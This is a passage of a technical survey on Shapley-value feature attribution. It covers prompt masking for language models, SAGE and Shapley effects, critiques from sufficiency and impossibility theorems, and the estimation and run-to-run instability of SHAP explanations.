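For images, we usually group pixels into patches, partly because treating every pixel as a separate player would create far too many coalitions. The Shapley values then depend on where the patches are. If a model detects a face only when two eyes and a mouth are visible, and each is in its own patch, those three patches get 1/3 each. If one patch covers both eyes, that patch gets 1/2 and the mouth's patch gets 1/2.

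Players can also be defined at several levels. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) first divides a prediction among six types of patient data, which requires only 64 coalitions, and then among the features within each type. It reports results for two references, the average patient and a sample of real patients, and finds that they give different answers when the model fills in missing data with averages. A type of data filled in this way can't get any credit when the reference is the average patient, but it can when the reference is a sample of real patients.

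### Removing words from a prompt

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) allows the players to be tokens, sentences or whole concepts, and uses an empty prompt as the starting point. Small players can cause problems when a prompt contains structured data. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of "Age: 50", which becomes "Age: 0" if the "5" is removed. The model would then respond to a newborn's age instead of a missing age. TabSHAP avoids this by treating the whole field as one player, so it keeps or removes the entire field.

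Researchers remove words in several ways, and each one creates a different game:

- **Deletion** leaves a shorter text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out that this shifts the positions of the remaining tokens and means splitting the text into tokens again.
- **Hiding from attention** keeps the token in place but stops the rest of the model from using it, which is the solution that paper chose for its tests. This requires access to the model's internal workings.
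- **A placeholder** takes the word's place, so "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a [MASK] hand" in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026).
- **Neutral wording** replaces the word with a less specific one, which someone has to choose.

An explanation can combine these methods. *Shapley in Context* (2026) illustrates baseline Shapley on financial text with the sentence "The company reported strong earnings". The method removes "strong" by deleting it, but removes "earnings" by replacing it with "financial statement". The attribution of "strong" is its average effect in two sentences, one with "earnings" and one with "financial statement", so a different replacement for "earnings" could change it.

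The paper that uses [MASK] claims that the placeholder removes a word's meaning without creating unfamiliar text. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It studies missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions when placeholders replace parts of its input. An image model correctly detected a tumour in one brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted across scans even when they avoided covering the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

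They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, on medical questions with some words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". To reduce the bias, they train a simple correction to the model's output scores that recovers its original answer from an input with parts removed. They report that this reduced the bias for images, text and tables. These tests didn't use [MASK], so they don't directly refute the claim about it, but any placeholder that was rare in a model's training data could have a similar effect. The correction also has a drawback, since the attributions then describe the corrected model instead of the original.

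Shapley's formula also requires a number for every coalition, but a language model produces text. Naudot and colleagues suggest scoring the text for sentiment or measuring its similarity to the answer for the full prompt. The second option shows how much each part of the prompt helps reproduce the original answer, whether or not that answer was right. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) states that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text generation.

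Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same coalition can have a different value each time. The formula uses most coalitions more than once, adding v(S) in one place and subtracting it in another. If the model generates a new answer for each use, the two values don't cancel and the attributions may not add up to the right total. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing one result for each coalition and reusing it. This restores efficiency for that set of answers, but another run could produce different answers and different attributions.

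### Dividing variance or error

Each attribution so far explains one case. To rank features over a whole dataset, many analysts average the absolute values of these attributions. We can instead define a single game for the dataset and apply Shapley's formula once.

Sundararajan and Najmi cite work by Art Owen from 2014 that divides the variance of a model's output, which measures how much its predictions differ between cases. Researchers call the results Shapley effects. The value function is

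v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]),

the variance of our best guess at the prediction when we know only the features in S.

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides the reduction in the model's error instead. It compares the model's error given only the features in S with its error given no features. A feature that makes the predictions worse can therefore get a negative value.

The loan population shows how much this matters. The model f = x₁ approves everyone with a high income, and we use conditional averages throughout. To measure error, we need to know who really repays, so we consider two extreme cases, one where the model is always right and one where repayment is a coin toss unrelated to the applicant.

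| Quantity divided | Total | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction, for an applicant with both features | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.045 |
| Reduction in squared error, model always right | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.045 |
| Reduction in squared error, repayment is a coin toss | −0.25 | −0.205 | −0.045 |

Home ownership gets 30% of the credit for the single prediction but only 18% of the variance. A third measure, the average size of the individual attributions, is 0.41 for income and 0.15 for home ownership, which gives home ownership 27% of the total.

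In the coin-toss case, guessing 0.5 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.25, while the model's confident predictions are wrong half the time and give an error of 0.5. Both features therefore get negative SAGE values, although their Shapley effects are the same as before. Shapley effects are suitable for finding what drives a model's predictions, and SAGE for finding what makes them accurate, so neither can replace the other when the model is bad.

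### Retraining the model

We can also calculate v(S) by training a new model on only the features in S and measuring its performance. The early regression methods did this with R², the share of an outcome's variance that a model explains. Retraining shows how useful the features would be to someone building a new model, but seeing how an existing model depends on them requires keeping that model fixed.

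In the population where high income and home ownership always occur together, marginal Shapley gives income all the credit for a fixed model that uses only income. If we instead retrain the model on each subset of features, home ownership alone performs as well as income alone, so each gets half the credit. An analyst deciding which data to collect would find the retrained result more useful, because either feature would be enough. Someone checking the lender's existing model needs the fixed-model result.

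Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs, because each model receives only real values for the features it was trained on. But it requires a separate model for every coalition, and the results depend on the training method as well as the data. The retrained models may also behave differently from the one in use, even when their accuracy is similar.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

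An importance score calculated from a limited dataset is only an estimate. Gnasso developed confidence intervals for a version of SAGE that uses conditional averages and measures error against the model's own predictions instead of the real outcomes. This version's values equal the Shapley effects by the law of total variance, as in the loan example where the model was always right.

The main difficulty is estimating the conditional averages from random samples. Chance errors in an estimated average make the squared gap between that average and the prediction too large on average. Gnasso therefore splits the samples in half, calculates the gap from each half, and multiplies the two gaps. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

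In simulations with 500 cases and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rate fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and more data didn't solve the problem. When the method assumed the wrong kind of dependence between features, the rate was 80% for one of the two affected features and 88% for the other.

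Another simulation used the model f = 2x₁ + x₃, in which the unused feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance of x₂ was 1.28, and the estimate was significantly different from zero in all 60 repetitions. With marginal averages, its true importance was zero, and the corresponding test was significant in only 5% of repetitions. We therefore can't tell from statistical significance whether a model uses a feature unless we know which game was tested.

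Gnasso also applied the method to a model that predicts the strength of concrete from eight features, using 800 samples. All eight were significant, led by age, cement and water. Each feature therefore carries information about the model's predictions, though some of that information could come from correlations with other features. For features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data or reporting one importance score for the whole group.

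## What a Shapley value does and does not tell the user

A person who asks for an explanation of a prediction may want to know what moved it away from a reference, what would change it, which features are enough to keep it the same, or how the model responds to small changes in her inputs. Shapley values are defined to answer only the first question, but people often use them to answer the other three.

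### Four questions about one decision

The lender in the previous section scored applicants with 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and approved one whose features all equalled 1. Her Shapley values were the same whether the cut-off was 3 or 5, but two of the other questions have different answers at the two cut-offs.

| Question | Cut-off of 5 | Cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What moved the decision from refusal to approval? | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |
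| What would reverse it? | Losing x₁, or losing both x₂ and x₃ | Losing x₁ and one other feature |
| What is enough to keep it? | x₁ with either x₂ or x₃ | x₁ alone, or x₂ with x₃ |
| Would a very small change in one feature matter? | No | No |

The applicant can't tell from her attributions whether she would still get the loan without x₁. The other two features give her 4 points, which is enough if the cut-off is 3 but not if it is 5.

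A Shapley value does not show the effect of removing one feature while keeping all the others, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), because the Shapley formula averages this marginal contribution with those from adding the feature to smaller coalitions. With a cut-off of 5, the effect of removal is 1 for x₁ and 0 for each of the other features, but these numbers cannot be read from the Shapley values.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues make the same point in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, and add an example with a single feature, so the attribution doesn't average over different feature orderings. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 has an output of 2 and an attribution of 2. She knows that her x is above average and that it raised her output, so she might try to increase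 x further. But the output peaks at x = 1, so any change in x would lower it.

Kumar and colleagues also borrow an argument from the philosopher Peter Lipton about what people accept as an explanation. Beetles of one species grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Lipton argues that the temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because long wings require the temperature but not any particular mutation. Kumar and colleagues conclude that splitting the result additively among the temperature and the two mutations conflicts with how people explain things.

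The beetle's wings follow the same rule as the lender with a cut-off of 5, so for a beetle with both mutations the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, a ranking that agrees with Lipton. But for a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, while Lipton would still prefer the temperature.

### Equal credit for unequal factors

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of 0. If any feature is absent, the expected product is 0, so v(S) = 0 for every coalition except the full one. Each feature therefore gets an equal share, f(x)/d, even if the features have different values.

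For the input (10, 1, 0.1), the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. Raising the first feature by 0.1 increases the output by 1%, while raising the third by 0.1 doubles it. The equal attributions are a reasonable explanation of the difference from the reference, since replacing any one feature with its mean of 0 makes the output 0. They do not measure how the model responds to small changes near this input.

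The example depends on the means being 0. If two independent features each have a mean of 1, the attributions for x₁·x₂ at (3, 1) are 2 and 0. But analysts often rescale features to have a mean of 0 before training a model, so the example could arise in practice.

Kumar and colleagues use it to criticise the additivity axiom, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. To show what additivity contributes, they consider a rule that gives nothing to dummies and splits the total equally among all other features. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy. For f = 10x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with means of 0, it gives each feature 5.5, while the Shapley values are 10 and 1. Additivity excludes this useless result. They argue that Shapley values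 are just as uninformative about products as the equal-split rule is about linear models.

The comparison is fair, but the equal shares come from symmetry and efficiency, not additivity. Every feature is interchangeable in the product's game, so those two axioms alone require each share to be f(x)/d. The sizes of the factors are lost earlier, when the value function assigns 0 to every incomplete coalition.

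Their critique also covers redundant features. Suppose a model approves only people who have both A and B, which are independent and each present in half the population. For someone with both, conditional Shapley gives each feature 0.375. Now add C, an exact copy of B, as a third player. A rises to about 0.417, while B and C get about 0.167 each, so their combined credit is less than B had alone. If B were a sensitive feature and C a harmless one that always matched it, two auditors of the same decisions could report very different numbers for B, depending on whether they included C.

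### What attributions recover from additive models

Shapley values do better on models that add up a separate curve for each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Statisticians call these generalised additive models. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that marginal Shapley values recover the curves exactly, up to a constant:

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − the average of fᵢ over the reference data.

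The curves can have any shape, and the features can depend on one another. Conditional Shapley values recover the curves only if the features are independent.

Plotting a feature's attributions against its values for many people therefore gives the model's curve for that feature. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on US census data and calculated attributions with KernelSHAP, a sampling method in the SHAP package. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the curve.

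This partly answers the objection about f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², which is an additive model with one feature. An attribution of 2 at x = 1 doesn't show that the function peaks there, but comparing it with the attributions of people with other values of x would. A developer can plot all of these attributions, while an applicant usually sees only her own.

The proof also explains why attributions reveal so little about the model's behaviour near the input x. Marginal Shapley values depend on the model's output at x and at mixtures of x with reference cases, even when those mixtures are far from x. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that, contrary to a common belief, these values don't approximate the model in a neighbourhood of the input and have no fixed relation to its gradient.

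When features interact, a plot of one feature's attributions against its values scatters around the curve. Each attribution includes an equal share of every interaction the feature takes part in, and we can't tell from the total how much came from the feature alone. For example, x₁·x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both give attributions of 1/2 and 1/2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, but resetting one feature to 0 removes the whole output of the product and only half that of the average. A feature can even get zero because several interactions cancel out.

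### Reporting interactions separately

Interaction indices separate these two models by also giving numbers to groups of features. The Shapley interaction index of features i and j averages

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over coalitions S of the other features, with the same total weight for each coalition size. This is the extra effect of having both features, beyond the sum of their separate effects.

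Bordt and von Luxburg extend the interaction index to a family called n-Shapley values, which assign numbers to groups of up to n features. With n = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, each pair gets its interaction index, and each single feature gets its Shapley value minus half the sum of the indices of all pairs that contain it. The numbers add up to the same total as the ordinary Shapley values. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), each feature gets 0 and the pair gets 1, whereas for (x₁ + x₂)/2 each feature gets 1/2 and the pair gets 0.

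An index can be confusing when it covers only groups smaller than the model's largest interaction. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, n-Shapley values limited to pairs (n = 2) give each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6, although no feature ever lowers the output. The Shapley-Taylor index, another extension to groups, instead gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that for marginal Shapley these two indices and a third, Faith-Shap, agree once n is at least the size of the largest interaction in the model.

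But a complete account quickly becomes long, because ten features have 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of all sizes. Interactions among many features are also difficult to estimate. In tests with a checkerboard function and up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, their estimates included nonexistent interactions among fewer features.

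They found that some ordinary classifiers rely heavily on large interactions. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, had very large interactions, even though it tended to be less accurate than an additive model. We can still explain its predictions by showing those cases, so large interactions don't necessarily make a model hard to explain by other means.

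### A tree whose deciding feature gets zero

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and later papers. They compare attributions with sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature.

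*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives the example of a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1, whose four combinations are equally likely.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| **x₁ = 1** | 1 | 1 |

The input being explained is (1, 1). As long as x₁ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂, so x₁ alone is sufficient for this output and x₂ is irrelevant. Changing x₁ alone changes the output to 3/2.

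The features are independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley agree. The coalition values are v(∅) = 3/4, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 5/4 and v({1, 2}) = 1. The attributions are

- φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 0
- φ₂ = ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4.

All the credit goes to the irrelevant feature and none to the one that determines the output. We can see why by comparing the input with one reference case at a time.

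| Reference case | Its output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3/4** | **0** | **1/4** |

Having x₁ = 1 raises the output compared with (0, 0) and lowers it compared with (0, 1), and the two effects cancel. The credit for x₂ comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 0), where changing x₂ first takes the output from −1/2 to 3/2.

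The exact zero is a coincidence. If the output at (0, 1) were 1.4 instead of 1.5, x₁ would get about 0.04. But the ranking would still be reversed, because x₂ gets the larger attribution whenever that output is between 1 and 2.5.

The example needs a strict definition of "the same output". The 2025 paper treats outputs that differ by at most 0.5 as the same, so 3/2 would count as unchanged from 1, and x₂ alone would also be sufficient and therefore relevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses exact equality for the same tree, so the argument holds.

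This problem can occur in continuous models as well as discrete trees. The 2026 paper describes one whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. At the input (1, 1), only x₁ is relevant, but the attributions are 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

### Scores built from sufficient sets

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function. One replacement sets v(S) to the probability that the output stays the same when we fix the features in S and draw the rest at random. Another sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A third sets v(S) to 1 if changing only the features in S can change the output, and 0 otherwise. For the tree, these give:

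| Value function | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the same output | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whether S is sufficient | 1 | 0 |
| Whether changing S can change the output | 1 | 0 |

They prove that the last two always give the same Shapley values. This is why the lender's two cut-offs gave identical attributions. The groups of features whose loss reverses the decision at a cut-off of 5 are exactly the groups that are sufficient at a cut-off of 3.

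With the sufficiency game, a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Adding features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so there are no negative marginal contributions to cancel the positive ones, as happens with x₁ in the tree. A feature contributes 1 only when it completes a sufficient set that would be insufficient without it, which means it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. The probability version doesn't have this guarantee. When a classifier outputs only 0 or 1 and the prediction is 1, that version is the average output again.

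To test the probability version, Létoffé and colleagues modified the SHAP package and ran it and the original on every input of six small decision trees. In 43 of 112 cases, the original package gave an irrelevant feature a larger attribution, in absolute value, than a relevant one, while the modified package never did. They took the trees from earlier work on such failures, so 43 in 112 isn't an estimate of how often this happens with ordinary models.

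Létoffé and colleagues built a program called nuSHAP for the sufficiency game. It averages over sampled orders in which features join, and it treats a set of features as sufficient if every sampled case that matches the input on those features has the same prediction as the input. They compared its ranking of the top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 for images of handwritten digits and 0.37 for census data, but 0.70 and 0.84 for two of the datasets where the model was a decision tree. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for those two datasets. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, because the programs measure different things.

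Sufficiency also has weaknesses as a measure of importance. For f = 10x₁ + x₂, changing either feature changes the output, so only the full set is sufficient under exact equality, and each feature gets 1/2. The equal-split rule that Kumar and colleagues used to defend additivity on linear models gives the same uninformative result. The sufficiency game also gives equal shares for a product of non-zero features. Allowing a tolerance can help, but then the scores depend on the tolerance.

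The scores are designed not to depend on how much the output changes. Létoffé and colleagues require that relabelling the outputs leave the scores unchanged, provided no other output becomes equal to the prediction. This makes sense for categories such as types of disease, but in the regression tree it means that raising the output at (0, 1) from 3/2 to 1,500 wouldn't affect either score.

Judging sufficiency from training data has the same practical problem as computing conditional Shapley values by exact matching. If every feature value in the data is unique, each feature counts as sufficient by itself, so all features get equal scores.

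Other formulas besides Shapley's can turn sufficient sets into scores. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) uses three indices based only on the minimal sufficient sets. For the lender with a cut-off of 5, these sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. The Holler-Packel index counts how many of them contain each feature, which makes x₁ twice as important as x₂ or x₃. The Deegan-Packel index splits each set's credit equally among its members and also gives a ratio of 2 to 1. The Responsibility index scores each feature by the size of the smallest set containing it, so all three get the same score. The Shapley values of the sufficiency game have a ratio of 4 to 1.

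### What the tree refutes

The tree doesn't refute Shapley's way of dividing a game, and Létoffé and colleagues explicitly blame the value function. But the average-output value function isn't wrong about the tree either. Learning x₁ = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if we learn it first and lowers it by 1/4 if we learn it second, so its average effect is zero.

The tree is still a counterexample to the common reading of a zero attribution as "this feature had no influence". The dummy axiom doesn't support this reading, because a feature can also get zero when its marginal contributions cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues take the reading from the literature on these scores, so their criticism applies to many real uses of the scores.

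A user who wants to know what guarantees the prediction should therefore look at the sufficient sets. For the tree, "x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1" is shorter and clearer than any pair of scores. Efficient methods for finding such sets exist for several types of classifier, but for others even finding one minimal sufficient set is computationally hard. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the sufficiency scores are hard to compute for some logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values we can compute efficiently.

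### An impossibility theorem

Misreading a Shapley value near zero can have serious consequences. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that took such values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on overall survival. They prove that, without further assumptions, attributions can be no better than guessing at questions like this.

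The theorem applies to methods with two properties. The first is efficiency, called completeness in the paper. The second is that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Baseline Shapley, marginal Shapley and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley lacks the second when features are correlated, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

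There are also conditions on the data and the model:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input.
- Some of the reference data lies outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
- The possible models include simple piecewise-linear functions, as neural networks of moderate size do.

A model with one feature is enough to show how the proof works. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, every efficient method gives the feature an attribution of f(1) − f(0).

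| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Slope at x = 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C: 3x − 1 up to x = ½, then x | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways when x increases. A and C have different attributions even though they behave identically for x ≥ ½.

In general, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. To construct one, we let the model depend on only one feature, give it the chosen behaviour near the input, and adjust its output elsewhere until the average over the reference data gives the chosen attribution.

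Now suppose a user sees an attribution of 1 and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with x. If she says "falls" with probability p, she is right about B with probability p and right about A with probability 1 − p. She could do equally well without looking at the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues state this in terms of sensitivity and specificity, the worst-case probabilities of being right when the output falls and when it rises. For any rule based only on the attribution,

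specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and random guessing already achieves equality.

A, B and C are all additive models, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values recover the curves of such models. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the attribution for a single input, because recovering a curve takes attributions for many inputs.

The theorem does not cover methods that use only the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input. The gradient at x = 1 distinguishes A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood, while methods covered by the theorem can still fail to do so.

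### Does it happen in practice?

The theorem describes the worst case, and real training might rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues first checked a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the reference data, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, which is a high error rate but still better than guessing at random.

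They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. The first task was to use the attribution's sign and size to predict whether increasing or decreasing the feature would give a higher output. The second was to use only the attribution's size to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

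SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method clearly beat guessing on images.

The result on direction is not very surprising, because even in a linear model the marginal attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative attribution for everyone below the mean. The sign shows the direction of the effect only if we also know which side of the mean the person is on, and the test did not account for this. A careful user of a nearly linear model could therefore do better than these experiments suggest. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which fixes the input and the reference data and allows any rule for interpreting the attribution. The sensitivity task doesn't use signs, but it has a similar problem, because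 a feature close to its mean can have a small attribution even when its slope is large.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. An applicant who wants to know whether $5,000 more income on her form would change the decision can get an exact answer by running the model once more, without any attribution.

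We can check a whole range of values by testing random points in it. This works if the output can't change faster than a known rate, because any noticeable change then extends over an interval that random points are likely to hit. In one example, an analyst wants to know whether ten pixels containing a watermark affect a model's output. The analyst looks for output changes of more than 1% when the pixel values change by 5%. With about 20,000 model runs, the test detects such a change more than 90% of the time and never reports one that isn't there.

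The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so this method can't search every combination in a large model. Like marginal Shapley, it shows only the effect of editing the form. The applicant would still need a causal model to find out what would happen if she actually earned more.

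## How much explanations vary in practice, and what people do with them

Two analysts can get different attributions for the same prediction because they chose different games, or because they chose the same game and at least one of them estimated its Shapley values badly. More computation reduces estimation error, but it can't remove a disagreement that comes from choosing different games.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a procedure for telling which of these has happened. The analysts first check that they are explaining the same output and the same features, then compare their value functions and reference data. Each then compares their result with a much longer run of the same method. They should report that the methods themselves disagree only if they find no difference in any of these checks.

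The distinction is less clear when someone samples the reference data. Suppose a lender fills in absent features using a random 100 of its 36,000 past applicants. The result is an estimate with some error if the lender wants to compare a new applicant with all 36,000. The same numbers can be exactly right if the lender wants to compare her with only those 100, in which case another random 100 would define a different game.

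### Estimating a Shapley value

Each added feature doubles the number of coalitions, and marginal Shapley requires one model run per reference case for each coalition. With 100 reference cases, explaining one prediction exactly takes about 100,000 model runs for 10 features and about 100 million for 20. Chen and colleagues note that the calculation is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every game.

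The simplest estimate uses a random sample of joining orders. We add the features one at a time in each order, record each feature's marginal contribution, and average its contributions over the sample. For the earlier lender who approves anyone scoring at least 5 on 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, the Shapley value of x₁ is 2/3. Estimating this value from 100 random orders gives a standard error of about 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

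These estimates add up to the right total however few orders we sample, so a user can't check their accuracy by adding them up.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with the SHAP framework, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the additive function that best fits the game, by choosing the φᵢ that minimise

the sum, over coalitions S, of π(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of φᵢ over i in S]².

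The weight of a coalition with s of the n features is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression has to fit those two exactly, which enforces efficiency. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 10 features, a single feature on its own has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

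If the regression includes every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. We can check this with the lender's cut-off of 5. With three features, all six coalitions between the empty and the full one have the same weight, 1/3. Of these, only {1, 2} and {1, 3} lead to approval, and the attributions must add up to 1. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so each gets (1 − φ₁)/2, and the sum of squared errors simplifies to φ₁² + 2(1 − φ₁)². This is smallest at φ₁ = 2/3, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

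KernelSHAP's error comes from using only a sample of coalitions to save time. If the sample contained the three single features and {1, 2}, but missed {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the best fit would give features 1, 2 and 3 values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so feature 2 would appear to matter as much as feature 1.

For some models we can avoid sampling coalitions by using the model's structure.

| Model | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
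|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exact, from a formula | Exact if the features are normally distributed, otherwise biased |
| Tree, or a sum of trees | Exact, with TreeSHAP's interventional mode | Biased, with its path-dependent mode |
| Neural network | Sampling, or faster approximations like Deep SHAP | Sampling, or a second trained model |

In 2025, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues extended these results in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They proved that baseline and marginal Shapley take polynomial time for several types of model, including decision trees and linear regression, even when a hidden Markov model, rather than a finite table of reference cases, describes the features. Polynomial time grows as a power of the problem's size, far more slowly than time that doubles with every feature. But they also proved that even these two versions are intractable for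 many neural networks and for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote.

Shapley values are linear, so if an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, we can explain each tree separately and add the attributions. Voting prevents this because it applies a cut-off to the total, which creates interactions between features in different trees. A lender may therefore be able to calculate exact attributions for a score, but has to estimate them for the resulting decision.

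### Rerunning SHAP on the same model

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much sampling matters in ordinary use. They trained five types of model on four datasets and explained each prediction five times, keeping the model and the input fixed but drawing a new set of 100 reference cases each time. They chose 100 because SHAP's tutorials often use that number.

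The table shows how often the feature with the largest attribution, ignoring signs, changed between runs of KernelSHAP on FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Each prediction has five runs, which give ten pairs to compare.

| Dataset | Predictions explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | Predictions where the five runs didn't all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
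| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Give Me Some Credit is a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. It has only 10 features, so KernelSHAP could use every coalition. The variation must therefore come mostly or entirely from the choice of reference cases. German Credit has 16 features, so sampling coalitions adds to the variation there.

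The attributions changed much less than the rankings. Hwang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between each pair of attribution vectors and compared it with the distance expected under a model of random variation. With 100 reference cases, almost no pair exceeded the expected distance on any dataset. The rankings changed because many attributions were small and close together, so small errors could reorder them.

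One applicant in the German Credit data shows how this affects an individual. The model gave a 94% probability that this person was a bad credit risk, and the five runs produced these results:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
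| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

No feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs, and two of the runs had no top-three feature in common. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But an applicant who saw only one run couldn't tell whether her explanation was stable, and she couldn't rely on the model's confidence to find out. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions sometimes did.

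Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones it changed them less.

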